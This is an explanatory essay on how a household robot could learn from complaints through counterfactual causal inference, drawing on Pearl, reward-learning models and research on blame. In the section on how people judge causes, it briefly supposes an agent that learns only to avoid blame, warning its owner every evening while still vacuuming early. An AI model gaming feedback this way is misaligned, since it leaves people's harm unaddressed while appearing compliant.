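# How robots can learn from human complaints by counterfactual inference

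## What a robot has to work out from a complaint

When a person complains about something a robot did, or about the result, the robot has to work out what to do differently. One way is counterfactual inference, in which the robot calculates what would have happened in the same situation if it had acted otherwise, and uses the answer to find out which of its actions was at fault. The mathematics comes from causal inference, a field that statisticians, computer scientists, economists and philosophers share. Roboticists have been slow to adopt it. In *The relevance of causation in robotics*, Hellström (2021) reviewed the field and found that cause and effect underlie many of its problems, but very few papers mention causation explicitly.

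In a well-known example from Pearl and Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018), a household robot starts to vacuum while its owner is still asleep. The noise wakes the owner, who tells the robot that it shouldn't have woken them. To behave better, the robot has to understand why the owner is upset. Judea Pearl is a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award, largely for developing methods in the 1980s that let machines reason with probabilities, and who then turned to cause and effect. The passage about the robot is very short. Robert Ness, a Microsoft researcher, retells it on SuperDataScience's *Causal AI, with Dr. Robert Usazuwa Ness*. He remembers finishing it and wanting to know what came next, and thinks this may have been when he conceived his own book on the subject.

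The owner wants the robot to learn that vacuum cleaners are noisy, that noise wakes people, and that this person minds being woken. From this, it can work out that vacuuming upstairs at noon is fine and that running the blender at six is not. The robot could instead conclude that it must never vacuum, which would prevent a repeat but leave the owner with a dirty house and a useless robot. If it concluded that it must never vacuum upstairs, where the bedroom is, it wouldn't clean the upstairs carpet even at noon, when nobody is asleep, and it might still wake someone napping on the sofa downstairs.

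All of these lessons fit the owner's remark, since a robot following any of them would have let the owner sleep that morning. Choosing among them is a separate problem that comes late in the process, after the robot has found out what it did.

### From the result back to the action

The robot left its dock, drove to the landing, lowered its brush and switched on a motor. The owner complains only about waking up, which was a result of the robot's actions rather than one of them. The robot has to reason backwards from the waking to the command that led to it.

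A natural test is to look for whatever made a difference, but this counts too many things as causes and misses others. Hellström explains this view of causation with nearly the same case, in which a robot vacuum cleaner starts up in the middle of the night and counts as the cause of its owner's waking because things would have gone differently without it. Having a liver is also necessary for getting cirrhosis, as Hellström notes, but nobody says that the liver caused the disease. Similarly, the robot's charging its battery overnight made a difference to the morning, and so did the owner's decision to buy a robot. The test misses causes when more than one thing would have been enough. If ten soldiers in a firing squad shoot at once, the victim would have died without any one of them, so no single soldier made a difference. Likewise, if a lorry sounded its horn outside the window just as the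 robot started up, the owner would have woken anyway, and the test would not count the robot as a cause.

### What "you should have" implies

The owner's wording helps to narrow the search. In a 2018 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect*, Pearl thought the first sign that robots had free will would be that they talk to one another in counterfactuals. In his example, one robot football player tells another that it should have passed the ball because a teammate was waiting for it. According to Pearl, the speaker is saying that a pass would have been better, and also implying that the other player could have controlled whatever urge made it act as it did, but didn't.

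The argument does not depend on free will. A reproach, meaning a complaint which implies that the agent could and should have acted otherwise, makes sense only if there was an alternative, which is why nobody reproaches thunder. "It was terribly loud this morning" is a complaint that leaves open whether anyone could have prevented the noise. "You shouldn't have woken me" is a reproach. The robot can infer from it that the owner is displeased and believes the robot could have acted differently that morning. This shortens the list of difference-makers considerably. The purchase of the robot and the thin bedroom door drop out, because the robot had no control over either. What remains is what the robot could have varied, such as when and where it vacuumed.

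The owner may be mistaken. If an electrical fault started the motor while the robot's software was idle, the robot made no choice that the owner could criticise. A robot that assumes every complaint is correct will learn something false from this one.

In the same interview, Pearl says that robots without our intuitions about cause and effect could not reply "I should have done better," and that people would then lose an important channel of communication with them. Pearl and Mackenzie write that an agent would need three pieces of software for this kind of reflection: a causal model of the world, a causal model of its own software (a superficial one will do), and a memory of how its intentions corresponded to events outside. In the vacuum case, the robot's memory would show that it started the motor at 6:30 outside the bedroom and meant only to clean the carpet. The robot could tell from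 the model of its own software that a timer set the starting time, and that it can change the timer. It would still need the model of the world to work out that the motor woke someone.

The idea goes back at least to 1950, when Alan Turing wrote about machines that learn. He said that an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness in the machine can probably think of a change that will improve it. Pearl took this up in his Turing Award lecture, *The Mechanization of Causal Inference* (2012), and asked why a machine with a blueprint of itself shouldn't trace the cause on its own.

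### A causal model of the household

Pearl's causal model is a structural causal model. It consists of a set of variables and, for each variable, an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and unobserved background factors. Here is a small one for the household. The owner works on some days, and on those days an alarm clock rings at 6:30, which is also the robot's usual starting time. Each variable is either true or false.

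- R: today is a work day. This depends only on background factors.
- V: the robot vacuums at 6:30. This depends on R and on the robot's timer.
- N = V. There is noise at the bedroom door exactly when the robot vacuums.
- W = R or (N and L). The owner wakes at 6:30 if the alarm rings, or if there is noise and the owner happens to be sleeping lightly (L).
- D = W and (not R) and M. The owner is displeased after waking at 6:30 on a day off, provided that this owner is someone who minds (M).

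L and M are background factors. The robot cannot observe them directly, though it may be able to infer something about them.

An equation in a structural model resembles an assignment in a programming language, with the causes on the right and the effect on the left. Pearl shows why the direction matters with a spring whose length Y is twice the weight X that hangs from it. If the weight is 1, the equations are Y = 2X and X = 1. The equations X = Y/2 and Y = X + 1 have the same solution, X = 1 and Y = 2. To find how long the spring would be if the weight were 3, we replace the equation for X with X = 3. The first pair then gives the correct length, 6, but the second gives 4.

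Replacing an equation like this is an intervention. *Artificial Intelligence 3e, Lecture 11.1* (Poole and Mackworth, 2023) defines an intervention as a change to a variable by some mechanism outside the model, and a causal model as one that predicts the effects of interventions. Setting X to 3 is written do(X = 3). This cuts X off from its usual causes and leaves the other equations unchanged. Pearl's example is a garden sprinkler that normally runs in the dry season. Someone who sees it running can guess that the season is dry and rain is unlikely, but turning it on gives no evidence about the season, so rain is as likely as it was before. Pearl traces the technique to economics, where Trygve Haavelmo modelled government price-fixing in 1943 by changing the equations, and Strotz and Wold later removed the affected equation.

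The five equations above save a robot from having to store the answer to every question it might face. Pearl estimated how many entries such a store would need for ten yes-or-no variables. The probabilities alone need about 1,000. Covering the possible actions multiplies this by another 1,000, and covering the counterfactuals multiplies it by 1,000 again, for a total of about a billion.

The weak point of counterfactual inference is that it depends on assumptions about causal structure. Ness explains that adding these assumptions lets one simulate what would happen if they were true. Hellström points out that a learner cannot get the direction of the causal arrows from observational data without further information or assumptions. Experiments can help, but a robot that runs its motor to test whether it wakes people will get more complaints.

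### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl and Mackenzie sort causal questions into three levels: seeing, doing and imagining. They argue that each level requires something the lower levels lack. An example with invented numbers for the household shows how much the answers can differ between levels. Suppose half of all days are work days. The robot vacuums at 6:30 on 80 percent of work days and 20 percent of days off. The owner sleeps lightly half the time, regardless of the day or what the robot does.

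Seeing means noticing which events occur together. According to its log of the last 100 days, the robot vacuumed at 6:30 on 40 work days and 10 days off. The owner woke at 6:30 on all 40 of those work days and 5 of those days off, or 90 percent of vacuuming days. On the 50 days without vacuuming, the owner woke at 6:30 only on the 10 work days, or 20 percent. A robot that relies on the log alone will conclude that vacuuming raises the chance of waking by 70 percentage points, though most of that difference is due to the alarm clock.

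Doing concerns what would happen if the robot set V itself. If it vacuumed at 6:30 every day, the owner would wake then on all 50 work days and about 25 of the 50 days off, or 75 percent of days. If it never vacuumed at 6:30, the alarm would still wake the owner on the 50 work days, or 50 percent. The effect of vacuuming is therefore 25 percentage points. The robot would use this figure if it had to choose one starting time for all days.

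Imagining means working out whether the owner would have slept on this particular morning if the robot had stayed in its dock. It was a day off, the robot vacuumed, and the owner woke up. In this model, the owner would certainly have slept on. No alarm rang, so the owner can only have woken because the vacuum made noise during light sleep, and without the vacuuming there would have been no noise. On a work day, the alarm would have woken the owner anyway. The 25 points are an average over all days, so they are the wrong answer for either morning.

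What separates imagining from doing is hindsight. Pearl and Mackenzie illustrate it with a man, Joe, who blocks a fire escape, and a woman, Judy, who dies in the fire. Would Judy have lived if the exit had been clear? Her death is itself evidence here, because it suggests that the fire was a strong one, and someone who knew only about the blocked exit would not have that evidence. No expression that uses only the do notation can capture the resulting probability. The owner's waking works in the same way. Before 6:30 the robot could give only even odds that the owner was sleeping lightly, and afterwards it knows. (The general calculation of a counterfactual follows the same route, from what happened back to the background factors and then forward again.)

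An owner who says "you shouldn't have woken me" is talking about one morning, so the robot has to reason at Pearl's level of imagining to understand the remark. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of causal reasoning in robots, adapts Pearl's levels to the questions people ask robots. A robot can explain what it is going to do, how and why from its goal, its plan and the conditions that trigger each step. But if it has changed its plan along the way, a person may ask "Why did you do this instead of that?", which concerns a course of action the robot never took. A reproach is close to the same question, except that the speaker has already decided the other course was better.

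The robot will also need to reason at the level of doing, which means predicting the effects of its actions. Once it knows that its vacuuming woke the owner, it still has to predict what would happen if it started at ten tomorrow.

### Complaints, rewards and corrections

Once the robot has an explanation of what went wrong, it still has to change whatever produces its choices. Part of that is its policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation, which could include "At 6:30, if the carpet is dirty, vacuum it." Many agents also have a reward function, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score that the agent tries to maximize. It might give 5 points for a clean carpet and subtract 20 for waking somebody. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts its policy towards actions that scored well.

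The owner's remark may point to a fault in the reward function or in the causal model, and the robot can't assume it knows which. If the reward function gave no weight to sleep, it needs a new term. If it did give weight to sleep, but the causal model had no link between the motor and the bedroom, the fault was in the model. The owner hopes the robot will learn both a fact about the world, that noise wakes sleepers, and a fact about what it should value, that this person minds being woken.

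Suppose the owner, instead of speaking, presses a button that gives the robot a reward of minus 1. The robot can infer only that something was bad, probably something recent. It could be the noise, the early hour, or a scratch the robot left on the skirting board yesterday, which the owner has only just noticed. Ness compares reinforcement learning to Pavlovian learning, in which a dog comes to respond to a stimulus without really understanding the underlying cause and effect. With enough mornings, some of them quiet and some of them late, a learner of this sort can tell the possibilities apart. But the owner loses sleep on the unsuccessful mornings and has to keep pressing the button. If the owner says what the bad result was, the robot can avoid most of this trial and error.

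A correction is feedback that shows or says what the agent should do instead, for example "vacuum after ten". The robot can write this into its policy without causal reasoning, which helps if its causal model is poor. But the correction doesn't include the reason, so a robot with nothing else to go on will vacuum at ten on the morning after the owner's night shift, and it won't avoid grinding coffee at six. From a complaint, the robot learns what the owner cares about and can use that in situations neither of them foresaw, but it has to work out what to do instead. In practice people mix the two, as in "You shouldn't have woken me, do the upstairs after lunch", and the robot should use both parts.

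### Whether learning systems can reason like this

In *The Book of Why*, Pearl and Mackenzie placed the learning systems of the day on the level of seeing. Pearl was blunter in Quanta Magazine, calling deep learning's achievements "just curve fitting", though he said he was impressed by how many problems it had turned out to solve. If learning systems were still limited to seeing, a network could be trained on any number of mornings and never understand the owner's remark.

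The claim is now outdated. Large language models, which learn mainly by predicting text, routinely answer questions about interventions and counterfactuals. Wu and Yu, in *Large Language Models and the Ladder of Causation*, argue that models such as GPT-4 refuted Pearl's criticism of AI. They also think that structural causal models keep their theoretical value and that the plan of giving agents an engine for causal inference is not obsolete. Pearl has conceded part of the point, according to *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind*, a LessWrong essay about an interview he gave to the magazine Amstat News. The essay suggests that text might be enough because it contains more than correlations. It also includes people's accounts of what they knew, what they did and what happened as a result, along with plain descriptions of causes.

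Language models still answer counterfactual questions unevenly. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of What If*, put 220 open-ended questions to six models, such as "what if smartphones had never been widely adopted?" Another language model broke each answer into causal links, checked whether the text supported them, and graded the answer against a list of requirements for that question. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.62 out of 100, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11, and GLM-5.1 scored lowest with 51.99. One recurring fault was premise drift, where a model accepts the supposition and then stops following it. In a household, a model might suppose that the robot stayed in its dock and two sentences later say that its vacuuming woke the owner.

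It is unclear what these scores mean for a robot, because the questions require long chains of consequences through whole societies and technologies, with no single right answer, and a complaint about noise is far simpler. The judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same developer as the winner. It checked whether the answer supported its causal links, not whether they hold in the world. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

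A robot built on even a mediocre language model doesn't need a complaint to learn that vacuum cleaners are loud and that noise wakes people, because those facts are in the model's training data. It still needs a way to find out what no text contains, such as whether the owner had the day off and how much this owner minds the noise.

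## What a complaint is evidence of

The robot can't directly observe how much its owner minds being woken, so it has to infer this from what the owner says and does. To do so, it needs a model of what leads the owner to complain. A remark is strong evidence of displeasure if the owner would make it only when displeased, but it is no evidence if the owner would be just as likely to make it whether or not they were displeased.

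### A model of the person who complains

The standard model comes from reward learning, in which a machine infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that it covers many kinds of feedback, including demonstrations, corrections, instructions, punishment and switching the robot off. The model treats each of these as a choice. The person could have responded in several ways, and the better a response fits what they want, the more likely they are to give it:

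P(c | a, θ) = exp(β · fit(c, a, θ)) / Σ exp(β · fit(c′, a, θ))

- c is the response the person gave, such as a complaint.
- a is what the robot did.
- θ stands for the person's preferences, usually as the weights in a reward function.
- fit(c, a, θ) is a score for how well the response serves those preferences.
- β says how reliably the person picks the best response. At 0 they pick at random, and as β grows they almost always pick the best one.
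- The sum runs over every response c′ in the choice set, which contains all the responses the person could have given.

A remark has no reward of its own, so Jeon and colleagues match each response to something the robot could have done, a step they call grounding. If the person does nothing, they match that to what the robot was already doing. They match punishment to what the person had expected the robot to do, because studies have found that people reward and punish robots relative to their expectations. The fit of a response is then the reward of the matched behaviour under θ. Punishment is the response in their scheme most like a complaint that doesn't say what to do instead.

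Here is an example with invented numbers. The robot starts with even odds that its owner minds being woken. For an owner who minds, the quiet morning they expected is worth 2 points more than the noisy one they got. For an owner who doesn't mind, the quiet morning is worth 1 point less, because the carpet would have stayed dirty. The owner can complain or say nothing, and β is 1. An owner who minds then has an 88 percent chance of complaining, and one who doesn't mind has a 27 percent chance. By Bayes' rule, a complaint raises the robot's probability that the owner minds from 50 to 77 percent. If β were 3, it would rise to 95 percent, and if β were 0, it would stay at 50.

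Expectations can also make the feedback useless. If the owner has come to expect noise at 6:30, a complaint and silence both correspond to the same noisy morning, so the robot learns nothing from either.

### Responses the person could have given

The robot hears what the owner said, but it has to guess what else the owner might have said. The guess matters because a response is evidence only in comparison with its alternatives. Jeon and colleagues give the example of the instruction "Do not go into the water". A robot that never moves would obey it, but a person who wanted the robot to stay still would probably have said that instead. In the same way, an owner who wanted no vacuuming at all could have said "never vacuum again", so "you shouldn't have woken me" is evidence against the most drastic lesson the robot might draw.

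A robot that guesses wrong about which options a person considered can badly misjudge what they want. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy wrapping is all they noticed. A robot that assumes the shopper also considered the cheaper, larger packet will conclude that they like flashy wrapping and paying more.

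Freedman and colleagues measured the damage in simulation. A simulated person picked the best path across a grid with patches of lava, choosing from a limited set of paths, while the robot assumed a different set. The robot's regret was the reward it lost compared with a robot that knew the true set. The median regret was zero for every type of mistake, so the wrong guess usually did no harm. Mean regret was highest, at 2.06, when the robot wrongly assumed that the best path was open to the person and also left out paths the person could take. It was 0.23 or less for every other type, and the highest single regret was 24.7. The person's choice can then be the worst of all the paths the robot thinks possible, which leads the robot to conclude that the person likes lava.

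Freedman and colleagues suggest robots should err towards assuming a large choice set. Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, recommend the opposite. Their example is a person using a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee, who can't help spilling some. If the robot assumes this person could have kept the cup level, it will learn to spill. They prove that, with a perfectly rational teacher, a robot that overestimates the choice set can at worst become certain of the wrong reward function, while one that underestimates it can at worst learn nothing. In a study with 10 students and three tasks, their robot compared each demonstration only with similar or simpler ones, such as the same movement with fewer joystick inputs. It estimated what the students wanted more accurately than when it assumed they could have demonstrated anything.

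The two papers disagree partly because Freedman and colleagues mostly drew their choice sets at random and looked at averages, while Jonnavittula and Losey were concerned with people who lack the ability to do what they want. Both papers studied demonstrations. For complaints, the better advice probably depends on whether the owner has spoken. If the owner has spoken, assuming a large choice set helps the robot rule out things they could have said but didn't. If the owner has said nothing, assuming a small one is safer.

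### Silence and timing

In the example above, silence would lower the robot's probability that the owner minds from 50 to 14 percent. This inference holds only if the owner could have complained. If the owner left for the airport straight after waking, they would have been silent whether or not they minded, so the probability should stay at 50 percent. The same goes for a guest who is too polite to complain, or an owner who has given up on the robot.

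People also choose what kind of feedback to give. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has chosen not to correct it or explain, which suggests that stopping it was more appropriate. An owner who could have pressed the off button but waited until breakfast to complain was probably less upset than one who ran out onto the landing.

The timing of an intervention can also help the robot. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, used data from 120 people who each spent an hour supervising a robot arm as it put blocks into matching holes. The arm sometimes aimed slightly off target or at a hole of the wrong colour, and people could move it by hand at any time. They believed it was learning from them, but it was following preset paths. The sessions produced 7,435 episodes and 3,585 corrections.

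The researchers trained a network to predict when people would step in. It predicted better from seven measurements of the arm's motion than from the path's efficiency alone, which is how the standard model would explain a correction. They then tried to infer which hole the person wanted. At the start of a correction, the inference can use where the person grabbed the arm and which way they are pushing. Adding the correction's timing improved the inference, except when the data included corrections from the last tenth of the arm's path. By the end of a correction, timing no longer helped, because people let go of the arm very close to the hole they wanted.

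The corrections were physical, so the study tests how a robot can interpret physical feedback but not speech. Timing should matter for speech too, since a complaint shouted from bed at 6:31 must be about something the robot has just done, while the same words at breakfast could refer to anything since the previous evening. Many participants also waited until the arm had nearly finished before they stepped in, so a robot that counted each second without a correction as approval would have inferred that they were happy with most of a bad path. Expectations also affect when people step in. In earlier work with the same participants, Wang and colleagues found that people stepped in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when the robot seemed more competent.

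### How people decide to blame

In the model so far, people complain because of what they want. Psychologists who study blame have found that complaints depend on much else too. *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014) describes blame as a judgement made in steps. People ask whether something violated a norm, whether an agent caused it, and whether the agent did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, blame depends on whether the agent had good reasons, and if it was unintentional, on whether the agent should and could have prevented the event.

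Nobody thinks the vacuum cleaner woke its owner on purpose, so on this theory an owner who blames the robot believes four things: that people should be left to sleep, that the robot caused the waking, that it ought to have prevented it, and that it could have. The robot can check each of these separately. Malle and colleagues argue that blame, unlike anger, needs a warrant. People may say that they are angry and don't know why, but it is socially unacceptable to say that someone deserves blame and give no reason. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later statement of the theory, explains that communities demand evidence for blame because blaming can do harm. If the robot asks an owner who blames it what it should have done, the owner should therefore have some answer.

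Spellman's *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals*, a reply to Malle and colleagues, argues that people's judgments of cause and blame may influence each other, going back and forth several times as people imagine how things could have gone differently. If that's right, the robot can't accept "you woke me" as an independent observation before it considers the blame, as it could if people decided on the cause first.

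In *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation*, Gilbert, Tenney and colleagues (2015) found that people judge a knowledgeable person to be more of a cause than an ignorant one who did the same thing. Gilbert describes their three experiments in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In one, Julia's lawnmower malfunctions and destroys her own prize tulips. Participants were more likely to name Julia as the main cause if they had read that a mechanic warned her about the mower. In another, Josh lends his car to a friend, who has a serious accident. Participants rated Josh as more of a cause if he knew the brakes were faulty, but if he had warned his friend about them, they rated him almost as low as if he had known nothing.

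The third experiment used Julia's story again, and participants listed four ways the tulips could have survived. When Julia knew about the fault, they listed things she had more control over, such as getting the mower repaired, and this was associated with higher ratings of her as a cause.

A robot that takes such judgements at face value will get its causal model wrong. Suppose two robots vacuum at 6:30 and wake their owners, but only one has access to its owner's calendar. That robot's owner will probably see it as more of a cause, though both motors were equally loud. (In formal definitions, blame also depends on what an agent knew, but causation does not.) Josh's case is more worrying because his warning lowered his rating although the crash still happened. A robot could announce every evening that it might vacuum early, and its owner would blame it less without sleeping any better. An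 agent that learns only to avoid blame may well keep giving such warnings and still vacuum early.

When several agents contribute to a harm, people can also blame one agent more even though another was more necessary for it. In *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain*, participants read about two agents, A and B, who both contributed to a death. They put the chance that the victim would have died anyway at 15 percent without A and 23 percent without B, so they thought A was more necessary. Yet they tended to blame B more. If one member of a household sets the timer and the robot starts the motor, the robot can't use its share of the blame to work out how much difference its action made.

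People assign blame better when they can see how the parts fit together. In the experiments in *Finding fault*, they assigned blame within a team of four that succeeded only if C, D and at least one of A and B succeeded. When all four failed, A's average blame was 5.75. It fell to 3.69 if only B succeeded, since A's failure then made no difference, and rose to 6.95 if only C and D succeeded, since A could then have saved the team. A robot's owner rarely knows this much about what happened. According to *Partisan Animosity as Blame*, people looking for ways a bad outcome could have been avoided tend to pick out controllable human actions and anything abnormal. So an owner whose robot took a new route that morning may blame the route for the noise, even if the usual one is just as loud.

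### Which offences draw a reproach

People often blame someone privately and say nothing. To find out when they speak up, sociologists at the University of California, Los Angeles, including Stivers and Rossi, studied recordings of everyday conversation in English and Italian. Their paper, *To err is human but to persist is diabolical* (2024), covers 103 cases in which someone broke a conversational rule or expectation, for example by ignoring a question or turning down an offer. It counts any open objection as a reproach, even a nudge such as "Your turn".

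Whether the offender gave an explanation mattered most. People reproached 7 of the 34 offenders who explained themselves (21 percent) and 55 of the 69 who didn't (80 percent). The explanations that averted reproach were usually specific and pointed to outside circumstances, like having a paper to write. "I don't want to" often failed. The seriousness of the offence mattered less. People reproached 75 percent of breaches of firm norms and 57 percent of departures from preferences, a difference that was not statistically significant. They reproached repeat offenders more strongly than first-time ones.

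The researchers looked for reproaches when they chose their cases, so these percentages don't show how often people object in general. They also left out offences unrelated to conversation, such as bad table manners. But if people treat robots similarly, the number of complaints a robot receives will depend heavily on how well it explains itself, and the strength of a complaint will depend on what came before it. For example, a furious remark on the fifth noisy morning doesn't mean that morning was louder than the first.

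The robot can still use such complaints by including the explanation in its model. Suppose an owner who minds being woken complains 80 percent of the time if the robot offers no explanation and 21 percent of the time if it does, while an owner who doesn't mind complains 5 percent of the time in both cases. If the robot starts from even odds that the owner minds, silence after an unexplained waking lowers that probability to 17 percent. Silence after an explained one lowers it only to 45 percent, so a robot that always explains itself will learn very little from silence.

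### Blame for robots

People blame robots somewhat differently from how they blame one another. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) starts from an online study in which participants judged whether to divert a runaway train so that it killed one miner instead of four. They blamed a human or a humanoid robot more for diverting the train, but a mechanical-looking robot more for leaving it alone. If blame were taken as direct evidence of which action was wrong, the right action would depend on the shape of the robot's body.

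Wächter and Lindner had 30 students talk with Immanuel, a robotic head that an experimenter secretly controlled. Immanuel described dilemmas that its robot colleagues had faced. For each one, the students said what the colleague should do, heard what it had done, and rated how much blame it deserved.

| Dilemma | Option A (median blame) | Option B (median blame) | Students preferring A / B |
|---|---|---|---|
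| Patient who won't exercise | Lie to motivate him (35) | Don't lie (10) | 16 / 14 |
| Child wants a forbidden film | Allow it (80) | Obey the parent (0) | 2 / 28 |
| Cashier gives 10 euros too much | Donate it to an orphanage (70) | Give it back (0) | 3 / 27 |
| Runaway train | Divert it and save four (30) | Leave it and save one (50) | 24 / 6 |

Wächter and Lindner added up the blame that robots following different ethical theories would receive. A utilitarian robot, which does whatever brings the most good to the most people, would always choose option A and receive 215 points of blame. A robot that follows rules such as "do not lie" and "do not cause harm" would choose option B and receive 60. One that ranks values such as conformity and benevolence would receive between 40 and 65, depending on how it breaks ties. Wächter and Lindner conclude that companion robots may do better with rules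 or values than with utilitarian calculation.

The totals are weaker evidence than they look. Wächter and Lindner derived the ranking of values from the same blame ratings they used to score it, so the robot that used it was bound to do well. The film and money cases account for 150 of the utilitarian robot's 215 points, and a utilitarian who considered the parent's trust and the cashier's loss might not choose option A in either case.

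The table does show that blame doesn't always match preference. Most students wanted the robot to divert the train, but those who heard that it had done so still gave it a median blame rating of 30. A narrow majority wanted it to lie to the patient, yet it received more blame for lying than for being honest. That difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A robot that picked the option with the least blame would have told the patient the truth, against the wishes of that majority.

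Other influences have more to do with the person who blames, and *Who is responsible?* (Stedtler and Leventi, 2025) reviews several. In one experiment, people blamed a robot almost as much as its human partner if the researchers described it as autonomous, but only about as much as the surroundings if they didn't. Other research has found that people assign more responsibility to partners that seem to have less agency. People who know how something turned out also overestimate how predictable it was. The owner, knowing that the noise woke them, may feel that the robot should have known it would, though it couldn't have been sure beforehand.

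Stedtler and Leventi's main concern is that blame depends on social power as well as wrongdoing. In one study they cite, men liked male robots that refused morally questionable commands, but not female robots that did the same. If such reactions carry over into complaints, a robot that learns from them would become more obedient with a woman's voice than with a man's.

### Blame as a diagnostic signal

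Blame may be useful evidence even with these distortions. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, an opinion article in the journal PNAS, argue that blaming an AI system produces useful information. People blame when something has violated their expectations, and the way they do it suggests where to look for the fault. Killoran and Park accept that an AI system can't be morally responsible, since in their view it lacks intention, moral understanding and the capacity to make amends. Some scholars have long treated blaming a machine as scapegoating, because it draws attention away from the people who built and deployed it.

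Public blame of a system can be sorted into three kinds. Some people say they don't understand how the system works, which suggests its makers explained it badly. Others say it overruled or ignored them, which suggests it took over decisions that humans should have kept. Others condemn it for something it should never have done, which suggests its design or use broke a shared norm. Investigators can then turn to the designers, companies or regulators concerned.

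The argument requires blame to vary with the underlying failures, but not to be fair, just as a smoke alarm can be useful even if toast sometimes sets it off. Some of the evidence supports this: people's blame in *Finding fault* closely followed the structure of the team, and the students who met Immanuel clearly distinguished between giving the money back and keeping it. But Killoran and Park don't test whether their three kinds of blame predict three kinds of failure, and they leave the link between blame and legal outcomes to future research.

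The biases do the most damage when people use the amount of blame to measure harm. A company that gives a specific, plausible excuse for each failure can expect fewer reproaches, and at least in conversation, the excuse doesn't have to be the real reason. Complaints that a system is hard to understand could therefore fade while the harm continues.

Silence is misleading here too, as Killoran and Park's opening example suggests. In 2023, families of patients who had died sued the insurer UnitedHealth, alleging that it used an algorithm to deny care that doctors had approved. According to the lawsuit, the company knew the algorithm had a 90 percent error rate and counted on fewer than 1 percent of patients appealing. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made all the decisions. If the allegation is true, anyone who took the lack of appeals as satisfaction would have concluded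 that the algorithm worked almost perfectly.

The owner's complaint is good evidence that the morning went worse than the owner expected, and it gives the household robot a good reason to investigate. It is much weaker evidence about the cause, because the owner was asleep when the motor started and is inferring what happened from having woken up, while the robot has a log of what it did and when.

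## Calculating what would have happened otherwise

The robot's log shows that the motor started at 6:30 and that the owner woke up. It can't show whether the owner would have slept on in a quiet house, because that morning never happened. The robot has to calculate the answer from a causal model. Vlontzos, Kainz and Gilligan-Lee (2021), in *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks*, set out Pearl's method for doing this in three steps:

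- Abduction: use what happened to update the probabilities of the background factors.
- Action: replace the equation for the action with the alternative, for example do(V = false) for not vacuuming.
- Prediction: solve the changed equations, using the updated probabilities.

### A truck in the street

In the household model above, only the vacuum could have woken the owner on a day off, so the answer to the counterfactual was certain. Usually there are other possible explanations. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that on a day off the owner sleeps lightly with probability 0.7, and that a truck loud enough to wake anyone passes at 6:30 with probability 0.1, regardless of how the owner is sleeping. The owner wakes (W) if the robot vacuums (V) while the owner is sleeping lightly (L), or if a truck passes (T), so W = (V and L) or T.

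| Background factors | Probability beforehand | Owner wakes if the robot vacuums? | Probability after the owner woke | Owner wakes if it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sleep, no truck | 0.63 | Yes | 0.863 | No |
| Light sleep, truck | 0.07 | Yes | 0.096 | Yes |
| Deep sleep, truck | 0.03 | Yes | 0.041 | Yes |
| Deep sleep, no truck | 0.27 | No | 0 | No |

The robot vacuumed and the owner woke. Abduction rules out deep sleep without a truck, since the owner would have slept through the vacuuming. The other three rows add up to 0.73, which was the chance of waking on a morning with vacuuming. Dividing each row by 0.73 gives the updated probabilities, and the probability that a truck passed is 0.1/0.73, or 0.137. For the action step, the robot sets V to false. For the prediction step, only a truck could have woken the owner without the vacuum, so the owner would have woken anyway with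 probability 0.137 and slept on with probability 0.863.

On a new night without vacuuming, the chance of waking is 0.1. The two figures differ because the owner's waking is evidence that a truck passed. Trucks pass on 10 percent of all mornings, but on 13.7 percent of the mornings when the robot vacuums and the owner wakes. The gap is much larger if the owner sleeps lightly only one night in ten. The probability of a truck then rises from 0.1 to 0.526 once the owner wakes, because the vacuum alone would probably not have woken them. A robot that skipped abduction would be 90 percent sure that the owner would have slept on without the vacuuming, when the correct figure is 47 percent.

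The same mistake could mislead a court. In *Counterfactual Analysis in Dynamic Latent-State Models*, Haugh and Singal (2022) ask whether breast scans would have saved a patient whose insurer wrongly refused to pay for them and who later died of cancer. In their model, a patient with undiagnosed invasive cancer has about a 15 percent chance of dying in the next period, compared with about 1 percent for a patient in treatment. If she died soon after treatment began, her cancer was probably aggressive, and earlier scans would have been less likely to save her. Haugh and Singal call an estimate that ignores this evidence invalid.

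Abduction is also the step that takes the most computation. Light sleep and trucks were independent beforehand, but they aren't once the owner has woken, because if the owner was sleeping deeply, there must have been a truck. The robot therefore has to store the probability of every combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of background factors. In 1994, Balke and Pearl proposed avoiding this with a twin network, which Vlontzos and colleagues combine with neural networks. A twin network contains two copies of the model, one for the actual morning and one for the imagined morning, which share the same background factors. The robot enters what happened into the actual copy, switches off the vacuum in the imagined copy, and calculates the probability of waking there with the ordinary methods for probabilistic models.

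### The probability of necessity

The figure of 0.863 is the probability of necessity of vacuuming, meaning the probability that the owner would not have woken without it, given that the robot vacuumed and the owner woke. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, write it as

PN = P(y′ₓ′ | x, y)

Here x is the action and y the outcome, a prime means "not", and the subscript marks what would have happened under do(x′). Lawyers use a similar test. Pearl notes in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a civil court holds a defendant responsible if the injury would, more likely than not, have been avoided without the defendant's action. The robot would be held responsible under this test, because 0.863 is greater than 0.5.

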